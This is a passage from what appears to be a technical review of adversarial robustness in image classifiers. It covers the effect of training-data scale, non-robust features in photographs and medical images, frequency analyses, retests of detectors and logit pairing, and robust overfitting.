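Most of these results can be reconciled if the effect of adversarial training depends on what the training attack removes. An attack that mostly disrupts accidental patterns, as small changes to a digit may do, helps a network that has seen few examples, while one that weakens the real signal makes the network rely more on accidental patterns. This does not explain why Tsipras and colleagues found a loss on full MNIST and Raghunathan and colleagues did not.

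Sample size may also affect the robustness of ordinary networks, though the evidence is poor. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained ordinary networks on increasingly large sets of real and generated images. As the sets grew, robustness fell and then rose, and the rise began earliest on MNIST, later on Fashion-MNIST and last on CIFAR-10. But the networks' gradients also shrank towards zero, and every attack in the study used gradients, so the attacks may have failed for that reason. Sun and colleagues argue that the robustness is real because they added no defence, but a very confident network can have tiny gradients without one. Only a gradient-free attack could have settled the question.

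### A problem that no realistic amount of data solves

The extra data needed in the Gaussian model grows with the square root of the dimension. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed problems on which it grows exponentially. They proved that for any number of training examples n, there is a family of two-class problems with three properties:

- Every problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
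- A simple learning method reaches 100% clean accuracy on all of them.
- Every learning method has less than 51% robust accuracy, averaged over the family.

For n = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the construction needs only 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, which allows about 4.2 million combinations. A table assigns each combination a label, and the labels follow no pattern. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

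Without an attack, a classifier that uses only the sign of the last feature is always right. An attacker with a budget of δ can set that feature to zero, and classification then requires the table. The training examples reveal at most 1.2% of the table's entries and provide no information about the rest, so robust accuracy is at most about 50.6%. With the whole table, it would be possible to classify every input robustly.

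Labels in photographs do have patterns, so robust image classification may not need this much data. But the theorem shows that robustness may not be learnable even when a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn.

Prach and Lampert looked for a similar structure in CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. The last 2,560 components account for only 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone reached 85% test accuracy. A network built to be certifiably robust reached 9%, no better than guessing. CIFAR-10 therefore also contains faint information that helps clean accuracy but that a robust classifier cannot use.

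They then measured the effect of the amount of data directly, using certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. They kept computation constant by making proportionally more passes over smaller training sets. Each doubling of CIFAR-10's training set added about 5 points. The MNIST curve flattened near the top, and the CIFAR-100 curve was almost flat at the smallest sizes before it rose. All three could be parts of the same S-shaped curve, with each dataset at a different stage. If so, an extra 10,000 images would help CIFAR-10 much more than MNIST, even with the same training method.

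More training on the same images helped much less. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy was about 62% with the original images alone. Prach and Lampert cite a later model that reached 78.1% with a million generated images added. At five points per doubling, accuracy would have reached about 84%, so the gains had probably begun to slow.

### Scaling up

Computer-generated images have made it possible to train on far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted the loss with a formula that, for generated images of perfect quality, becomes

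$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Lower-quality images raise E, so adding more of them cannot fully make up for their poor quality.

The fit suggested that earlier work had used too little data and networks that were too large. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%.

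The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the paper's best model took a little over 10²¹. This estimate extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion from one family of architectures and one training method, and a better method could change the estimate a great deal.

The human score of about 90% is also a rough estimate. Three members of the research team classified only the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong, and Bartoldson and colleagues assumed people would get all the others right. Without the 727 images that they judged no longer fit their labels, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Some of the errors on CIFAR-10 that seem to come from too little training data therefore come from these invalid test images.

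At ImageNet scale, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 classifiers trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The share of attacks that succeeded was about 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times more training data and 13.4 points lower with ten times more parameters. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the simple trend for data partly reflects model size. Data quality mattered too, since the largest DINOv2 model, trained on carefully selected images, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many.

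Zimmerli and colleagues used visible changes as attacks, such as geometric masks, added objects and changes of artistic style, with no limit on their size. Their figures cannot be compared with AutoAttack results and don't show how much data adversarial training needs. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet result comes from adversarial training, but it does not isolate the effect of data because they enlarged both the model and the dataset.

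### Drawing learning curves

A researcher should plot clean and robust accuracy against the number of training images for each dataset before attributing a difference in robustness to the kind of image. Repeatedly halving the training set gives points evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each subset should have balanced classes and be drawn from the next larger one. The researcher should train one network normally and another adversarially on each subset, with several runs for small subsets because the choice of images and starting weights affects those results more.

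The number of training steps should stay the same at every dataset size, or the curve will reflect differences in computation as well as data. The training budget and regularization may need retuning for each subset. Robust accuracy can fall late in training, so a separate validation set should be used to choose when to stop.

If robust accuracy is still rising at the full size of one dataset but is flat on the other, more data could shrink the gap. If it is flat on both and the gap is still large, more data of the same kind is unlikely to close it, and the images, labels or training method are more likely explanations. When robust accuracy on new images is low, robust accuracy on the training images helps explain why. A network that fits attacked training images but fails on new ones has a generalization problem, while one that cannot fit them may be too small or poorly trained.

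Datasets with different numbers of classes also need to be compared with the same number of images per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the fair counterpart is a 5,000-image subset of CIFAR-10 with 500 per class. If robust accuracy is far lower on that subset than on full CIFAR-10, some of the 31-point difference between Wu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may come from the amount of data rather than the finer labels.

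## Repeating feature-based explanations on other kinds of image

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples exploit faint patterns in images, rather than flaws in a particular network that are unrelated to the data. These patterns, which they called non-robust features, really do predict the label, but an attacker can reverse them. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, so it was an open question whether other kinds of image also contain such patterns.

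In their definition, a feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful but non-robust if

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

The first condition means that f agrees with the label on average. The second means that an attacker who chooses changes δ from the allowed set S can make f disagree with the label on average. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' synthetic task meet both conditions by design. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues looked for them indirectly.

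### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment has six steps:

1. Train a network on ordinary images in the ordinary way.
2. Pick a target class for each training image. A photograph of a dog might get the target "cat".
3. Perturb the image with PGD to make the network classify it as the target.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. It still looks like a dog, but its label is now "cat".
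5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The ℓ2 budgets were 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, both about two brightness levels per pixel value. To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. If the perturbations only exploited flaws in the first network, the second network would learn nothing from them that applies to ordinary photographs.

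Ilyas and colleagues chose the target labels in two ways. With random targets, an image's visible content gives no information about its new label. With fixed targets, they relabeled every image in a class as the next class in the list, so dogs might always be labeled as cats. The visible content then predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would get the test images wrong.

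| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

All four results from perturbed images are far above the 10% or 11% expected from random guessing. The figures for fixed targets are lower but more convincing, because the network could have learned an easy visible pattern and still learned the faint one. On CIFAR-10, it gave the answer the visible content suggested on only 16.2% of test images.

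In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes are breeds of dog, so a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Neither training set encourages that answer, because random targets make all nine labels equally common and fixed targets give the dog label to images from a much smaller class. But because of the imbalance, the correct answers behind the 64.4% could be largely on images of dogs, and the higher scores on Restricted ImageNet do not show that its non-robust features are stronger than those of CIFAR-10.

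### Leaks, controls and a counterexample

A perturbation could also add faint visible features of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on non-robust features. With random targets, a new network trained on these images reached 25.2% accuracy, so leaked visible features could account for part of the original 63.3%. With fixed targets, it reached only 5.8%, and it gave 65.5% of test images the label that their visible content had been paired with in training. Leaked features therefore can't explain the 43.7% accuracy in the original fixed-target experiment.

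The explanation also accounts for transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others. Two networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from this set were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

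Some adversarial examples, however, do not come from useful non-robust features. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network without transferring to others, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. The relabelling experiment shows that useful non-robust features exist and that ordinary attacks exploit them, but not that removing those features would eliminate every adversarial example.

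Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they started with an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as the training image did. They then gave the adjusted photograph the training image's label. They made a second set of images in the same way with an ordinary network.

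| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images matched to a robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Images matched to an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

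Changing the images gave some robustness without any attacks during training, but much less than adversarial training did.

### The same experiment on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (April 2026). They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images: PathMNIST (tissue slides), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (CT slices) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound). They shrank the images to 32×32 and perturbed them with 100 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, using random targets. They trained every network from random weights because pretraining on photographs could have introduced features learned from those photographs.

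On all five datasets, the networks trained on relabelled images did well above chance on ordinary test images. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. An ordinary network reached 88.55% on PathMNIST, so the non-robust features alone recovered about 62% of its advantage over guessing. The same calculation for random targets on CIFAR-10 also gives 62%, though the match is partly luck because the norms and accuracy measures differ. Non-robust features clearly occur in other kinds of image as well as photographs.

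Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so some of the accuracy could come from leaked visible features. The leak on CIFAR-10 was too small to explain a result like PathMNIST's, but the fixed-target version would be worth running on a two-class task such as PneumoniaMNIST.

Networks trained with TRADES to rely mainly on robust features lost between 2 and 12 points of clean accuracy, with PathMNIST falling from 88.55% to 76.08% and OctMNIST from 82.90% to 72.60%. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, these networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, while ordinary networks kept almost none. The robust networks also did better when noise, blur, compression or changes in contrast altered the test images, except on PneumoniaMNIST. On the altered OctMNIST images, the robust network scored 60.90% and the ordinary one 27.72%. Non-robust features therefore helped as long as the test images came from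 the same source and were in the same condition as the training images, which a hospital with several scanners cannot assume.

### Other ways of learning

All of these networks learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are still useful to networks that learn without labels. They tried three self-supervised methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. After this training, a linear classifier learns to predict the labels from the network's internal values.

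Li and colleagues trained on matched images, built to share hidden-layer values with either a robust or an ordinary network. They divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy on natural images. On CIFAR-10, they tested three self-supervised methods and ordinary supervised training, and the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised training but 0.141 with diffusion. For robust features, the ratios were 0.880 and 0.861, respectively.

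The way the images were made offers a simpler explanation than Li and colleagues' conclusion that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. An image matched to an ordinary network still looks mostly like the unrelated photograph it started from, but its label belongs to a different picture. Nothing in training without labels favours a faint pattern over the visible content, which is useless for predicting the labels assigned to these images. Even so, 0.307 is well above the ratio of a little over 0.1 that guessing would give.

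The result narrows the original claim. Non-robust features predict labels on new photographs, and supervised networks learn them, but a network trained differently may make little use of them. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

Li and colleagues also retested the robustness of networks trained on images matched to a robust network. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 18.93%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which allows larger changes, accuracy was 12.37% for one supervised network and only 0.23% for the worst-performing self-supervised method. The original measurement was roughly right, but the robustness is too small and too dependent on the training method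 to support the idea that fixing the data would be enough to make networks robust.

### Fine patterns and broad ones

Many researchers came to think of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency patterns. Frequency means how quickly brightness changes across an image. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 is low-frequency because its brightness changes slowly, as in a clear evening sky. A row with values 0.53, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.47 is high-frequency because its brightness alternates at every pixel, as in fine stripes. Averaging neighbouring pixels turns the second row into a flat 0.5 and hardly alters the first. If adversarial perturbations were all high-frequency, blurring or JPEG compression would remove them.

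High-frequency patterns can be useful for classifying images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on images from which they had removed nearly everything except the fine detail. The networks reached more than 50% accuracy, although a person could barely see anything in the images. But networks trained on images blurred into blobs of colour also exceeded 30% accuracy.

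Yin and colleagues then measured the frequencies in PGD perturbations. Perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, so they look fine-grained compared with photographs, which consist mostly of low frequencies. Perturbations against an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies. Ordinary networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were sensitive to added wave patterns at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who can't use fine patterns can still use many coarser ones. Yin and colleagues concluded that defences that remove high frequencies shouldn't be expected to withstand a determined attack.

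*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a ResNet-18's output depends on the dataset. The researchers used attack budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet.

| Dataset | Most influential frequencies, ordinary training | After adversarial training | Accuracy lost when training without 90% of low frequencies |
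|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | high | shift towards low | about 2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | low to middle | more concentrated there | about 10% |
| ImageNet | low to middle | more concentrated there | about 35% |

For the last column, Maiya and colleagues removed a random 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training and tested on complete images. This hardly affected the CIFAR-10 network's performance. The result fits the idea of useful non-robust features, because fine patterns seem to carry much of the label information on CIFAR-10. The networks could still learn from the low frequencies left in each image, so the figures understate how much each dataset depends on low frequencies.

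Earlier work on CIFAR-10 had concluded that adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. On the two ImageNet datasets there was little room for such a shift, since the ordinary networks already relied on the lower frequencies. Maiya and colleagues saw the same pattern with a VGG-16, with ImageNet pictures shrunk to smaller sizes, and with ℓ2 attacks, so architecture, resolution and norm do not explain the difference between the datasets. The pattern also agrees with Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' finding that swapping the frequencies of the images largely reverses the directions in which networks are weak.

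Yin and colleagues' ImageNet result looks different mainly because they tested something different. They added fixed wave patterns that would disturb most networks if made strong enough, whereas Maiya and colleagues followed the gradients an attacker would use. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its architecture and training method as well as the dataset.

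The difference matters for defences. Maiya and colleagues varied the weight given to low frequencies in the training perturbation. On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, a higher weight generally meant more robustness and less clean accuracy, though robustness on ImageNet fell steeply at a weight of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then collapsed, because the training no longer covered the high frequencies that attackers use on that dataset. A weight tuned on Tiny-ImageNet or ImageNet would probably be a poor choice for CIFAR-10, and vice versa.

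### Are medical images easier to attack?

Finlayson and Kohane (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, had already fooled classifiers in three clinical fields. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, argued that medical classifiers are more vulnerable than classifiers of photographs. They trained ResNet-50 networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in pictures of skin. PGD with a perturbation budget of only 1/255 reduced accuracy from 91.03%, 93.99% and 87.62% on clean images to 0.00%, 0.00% and 0.43%, respectively.

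For photographs, Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study in which targeted attacks usually needed more than 8/255. Those attacks had to produce one particular wrong label, while the medical attacks could succeed with any error, so the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues is a better comparison. An ℓ∞ change of 1/255 moves a 32×32 colour image by at most 0.22 in the ℓ2 norm, and that network's accuracy was only 4.49% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Norm and resolution still differ between the two experiments, but an ordinary network for photographs can evidently fail at about the same scale as the medical networks, so the eightfold gap between photographs and medical images comes largely from the choice of attack.

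The number of classes does not explain any greater vulnerability of medical image classifiers. When Ma and colleagues added a third and a fourth diagnosis to the chest X-ray task, accuracy under the one-step attack at 0.3/255 fell from 16.26% with two classes to 10.07% with three and 3.01% with four. Medical tasks usually have few classes, so they should be easier to defend than ImageNet, which has a thousand. The added diagnoses were also harder to recognize, since clean accuracy fell from 93.99% to 84.26%, so the number of classes may matter less than these figures suggest.

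Ma and colleagues mainly attribute the vulnerability of medical image models to networks that are too large for simple medical tasks. As evidence, they show that the loss rises much more sharply around medical images than around photographs. But this comes close to restating that the models are vulnerable, and they used a ResNet-50 throughout, so they did not vary network size. Training small and large networks on the same X-rays would test the idea directly.

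All their networks also started from ImageNet weights. Mouton and colleagues' networks did not, and AutoAttack at 4/255 still made nearly all of their predictions wrong, so medical classifiers can be vulnerable without pretraining. Whether pretraining makes them more vulnerable is unknown. Testing this would require training the same network with and without pretraining, then attacking both versions at perturbation budgets small enough to show a difference. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports very high success rates for attacks on seven networks on four medical datasets, but it doesn't provide this comparison either, because the networks kept their ImageNet weights unchanged and were never trained on medical images.

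Ma and colleagues found that simple detectors using a network's internal values separated attacked medical images from clean ones almost perfectly, while similar detectors often did much worse on photographs. However, the attacks were not designed to evade the detectors, and Yin and colleagues warn that many published claims of detection have proved false for that reason.

### Measuring how close the classes are

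Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, made a more controlled comparison. They used seven radiology datasets and four ordinary image datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST), and made every task a two-class classification. They resized all images to 224×224, used training sets of 500 to 1,750 images, and trained the same six networks on each dataset. The number of classes, the architecture and the amount of data therefore cannot explain a difference between the two groups.

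They propose a measure called label sharpness, estimated from 1,000 images with labels 0 and 1:

$$\hat K=\max_{j,k}\frac{|y_j-y_k|}{\lVert x_j-x_k\rVert_2}$$

The numerator is 1 for two images with different labels and 0 otherwise, so label sharpness is the inverse of the separation that Yang and colleagues measured, but in the ℓ2 norm. It was typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the medical datasets and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the others, so the closest pair with different labels was about two and a half times closer in the medical images. This makes sense, since a small tumour can change the diagnosis without changing the rest of the scan.

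Konz and Mazurowski found that label sharpness was negatively correlated with robustness over a range of attacks, and that networks trained on medical images were substantially more vulnerable than those trained on photographs. This is better evidence that medical networks really are less robust than the comparison by Ma and colleagues. Konz and Mazurowski also measured intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent ways the images vary. It helped predict ordinary test error within each group, but it does not distinguish medical images from photographs because both groups covered a wide range of values.

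It is less certain that label sharpness is the cause. The eleven datasets fall into two groups, so anything else that distinguishes scans from photographs could be the cause instead. For example, chest X-rays all show the same body parts in the same position, so any two are fairly close together, whatever their labels. Assigning the labels at random and measuring again, as Yang and colleagues did for separation, would show how much of the difference comes from this similarity. That control is worth running before using label sharpness to predict which new dataset will be hard to defend.

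## Retesting defences and training effects on harder datasets

Histograms, separation and learning curves can suggest whether a defence will carry over to a new dataset, but only a retest can confirm it. Many early defences against adversarial examples failed when retested. Some had relied on a quirk of MNIST, and nobody had attacked the others hard enough on any dataset. Effects that appear during adversarial training also need retesting, since their size and timing vary with the images and the perturbation budget.

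### Detectors that worked on digits

Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both. The paper's attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. The table gives results for an attacker who doesn't know that a detector is present, which is the easiest case for the defender. A false alarm is an unaltered image that the detector flags.

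| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to recognize adversarial examples (two versions) | 98% and 98.5% detected | 70% detected, 40% false alarms |
| Principal components of the pixels | detects attacks | finds no difference |
| Kernel density in the last hidden layer | detects attacks | does not work |
| Principal components of hidden layers | 62% detected, 37% false alarms | 56% detected, 40% false alarms |
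| Variation under dropout | 75% detected | 95% detected |

The pixel detector, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses principal component analysis to split each image into patterns, ordered from most to least by how much the images vary along each. Attacked MNIST digits contain far more of the last patterns than clean digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the image. MNIST's creators centred each digit in a larger black frame, so the outermost pixels are almost always exactly 0, and the last 74 patterns account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation. An ordinary attack leaves faint grey marks in the frame, which increase the last patterns. The difference disappears on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no empty frame. Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade the detector by changing only the first patterns.

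Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector checks whether an image's hidden-layer values resemble those of training images in the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the attacked images scored as more typical of their new class than the original images did of theirs. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the method acts like a nearest-neighbour classifier, an approach already known to help on MNIST.

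The dropout detector, also from Feinman and colleagues, is the exception because it caught more attacks on CIFAR-10 than on the easier MNIST. It runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags images on which the answers vary.

An attacker who knew about the ten detectors could evade all of them. The one based on dropout was the hardest to evade. It still caught 60% of adversarial examples from the first attack tailored to it, and would have looked fairly strong if testing had stopped there. Carlini and Wagner then attacked several fixed dropout patterns at once, and 98% of attempts succeeded.

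The extra distortion needed to evade a detector is also easier to notice on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, evading the kernel density detector raised the average ℓ2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, evading a detector that reads the network's inner layers raised the average by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the larger change is still only about one brightness level per pixel value.

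### Which datasets to use

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine recent defences. If a paper claimed robustness on MNIST and another dataset, they attacked the defence only on the larger dataset. They therefore tested six defences on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet and one on MNIST. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, and new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

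The rule is an efficient way to refute a general claim, but it doesn't show whether the defence works on digits. Understanding why a defence fails requires both results. Carlini and Wagner noticed the border pixels only because they compared the two datasets.

RobustBench covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not MNIST. Croce and colleagues wanted well-defined tasks with established perturbation budgets, within which an image's true label should not change. They also wanted many models per task, because researchers had been testing new attacks on the same two defences for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and some attacks may have become specialized to them.

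MNIST would be a poor fit for these aims. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that its usual perturbation budget of 0.3 is large enough to turn some digits into others. RobustBench also excludes models whose gradients are zero, such as those that round their inputs, because standard attacks can't reliably measure their robustness. On MNIST, that rule would exclude hard thresholding, a simple baseline that any new defence should beat.

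The leaderboard is weighted towards CIFAR-10. In 2021 it had 63 entries for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and only 6 on ImageNet, so a trend across all entries was mostly a trend on one dataset. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more robust on variants of it, including newly collected test photographs, but these variants have the same ten classes, which makes this a much easier test than moving to ImageNet.

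### A defence announced on ImageNet

A hard dataset does not make up for a weak attack. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a defence that acts on a network's logits, the scores it gives each class before converting them to probabilities. Adversarial training asks only that a clean image and its attacked version get the same label. Logit pairing also penalizes differences between their scores:

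$$J+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\lVert f(x_i)-f(\tilde x_i)\big\rVert_2^2$$

J is the usual training loss, f(x) is the list of logits, x̃ᵢ is the attacked version of image xᵢ, m is the number of images in the batch, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

The reported gain was largest on ImageNet, the hardest dataset. Compared with adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, pairing raised robust accuracy from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST, from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, and from 3.9% to 27.9% on ImageNet. The ImageNet attacks had a budget of 16/255, were designed to produce particular wrong labels, and took at most ten steps.

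Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, gave the attack up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen label on 98.6% of images. When any wrong label counted as success, accuracy was 0.1%. Pairing had made the loss bumpier around each image, so the attack needed more steps to succeed. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from different, unreleased models. The retest therefore shows that the released ImageNet models had almost no robustness, but it doesn't directly refute the published 27.9%.

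Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, then trained networks on three datasets. They also tested logit squeezing, a method from the same paper that penalizes large logits. It takes less compute because it needs no attacks during training. Each cell gives accuracy under PGD with default settings, then under their strongest PGD attack.

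| Training method | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 16/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, labels learned from clean images | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| Adversarial training with pairing | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

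On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked much better than adversarial training under the default attack but did worse under the strong attack. On MNIST, more and larger attack steps reduced logit squeezing's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and 10,000 random restarts reduced it to 5.0%. A single run of SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, left accuracy at 54.1%. One run of an attack that doesn't use the network's own gradients can therefore fail to reveal gradient masking.

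The robustness of logit pairing without adversarial training also depends on the dataset. It matched adversarial training on MNIST and slightly beat it on CIFAR-10, but had almost no robustness on Tiny ImageNet. The training attacks may explain part of this difference. On Tiny ImageNet, Mosbach and colleagues aimed them at the least likely label, which gives weaker training than attacks that accept any wrong label. The evaluation attacks there also aimed for particular labels, so the Tiny ImageNet figures would probably be even lower under attacks that accept any wrong label.

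### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can usually train for a long time without getting worse on new images, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarially trained networks often get worse. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls, which they called robust overfitting. They found it on all four datasets they tested, which did not include MNIST.

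| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

With ℓ2 attacks, the fall was 1.2 points on SVHN, 2.7 on CIFAR-10, 5.7 on CIFAR-100 and 31.8 on ImageNet. Accuracy fell on all four datasets, but the sizes are hard to compare, partly because the architectures differed. The ImageNet networks were also existing robust models that Rice and colleagues trained further, and their accuracy swung widely from one pass over the data to the next. Measuring from the best point on such a noisy curve exaggerates the fall, particularly because that point was chosen using the test images.

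On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. On SVHN, it peaked before any cut. Gentler learning-rate schedules smoothed the curve, but they lowered the peak and did not prevent the fall that followed. Clean accuracy can't be relied on to detect this fall, since on CIFAR-10 it rose from 86.1% to 86.6% while robust accuracy fell by eight points.

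The fall in accuracy probably occurs because the network fits details of the attacked training images that don't recur in new ones. But Rice and colleagues could not explain why adversarial training suffers so much more from this than ordinary training. Changing the size of the network did not prevent it, and neither penalties on large weights nor standard ways of altering the training images worked better than stopping training early. Only extra unlabelled images gave a higher peak accuracy, and accuracy then varied a lot between checkpoints. Today's leading CIFAR networks train on millions of generated images, so the eight-point fall measured on 50,000 photographs may not apply to them.

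Robust overfitting can also create false findings about defences. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which people took as a clear improvement over PGD adversarial training. Rice and colleagues reached 43.2% with plain PGD training by stopping it at its best point, and the error of TRADES rose to 50.6% when they trained it to the end. Much of the apparent improvement came from comparing TRADES at its best point with PGD training that had already overfit.

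Comparisons between datasets also depend on when in training robustness is measured. In the table, models are 19.5 points more robust on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet at their best checkpoints, and 34.1 points more robust at the end of training. Kunhardt and colleagues found that the robustness gap between their MNIST and CIFAR-10 ResNet50s appeared only after the first pass over the data.

### Catastrophic overfitting

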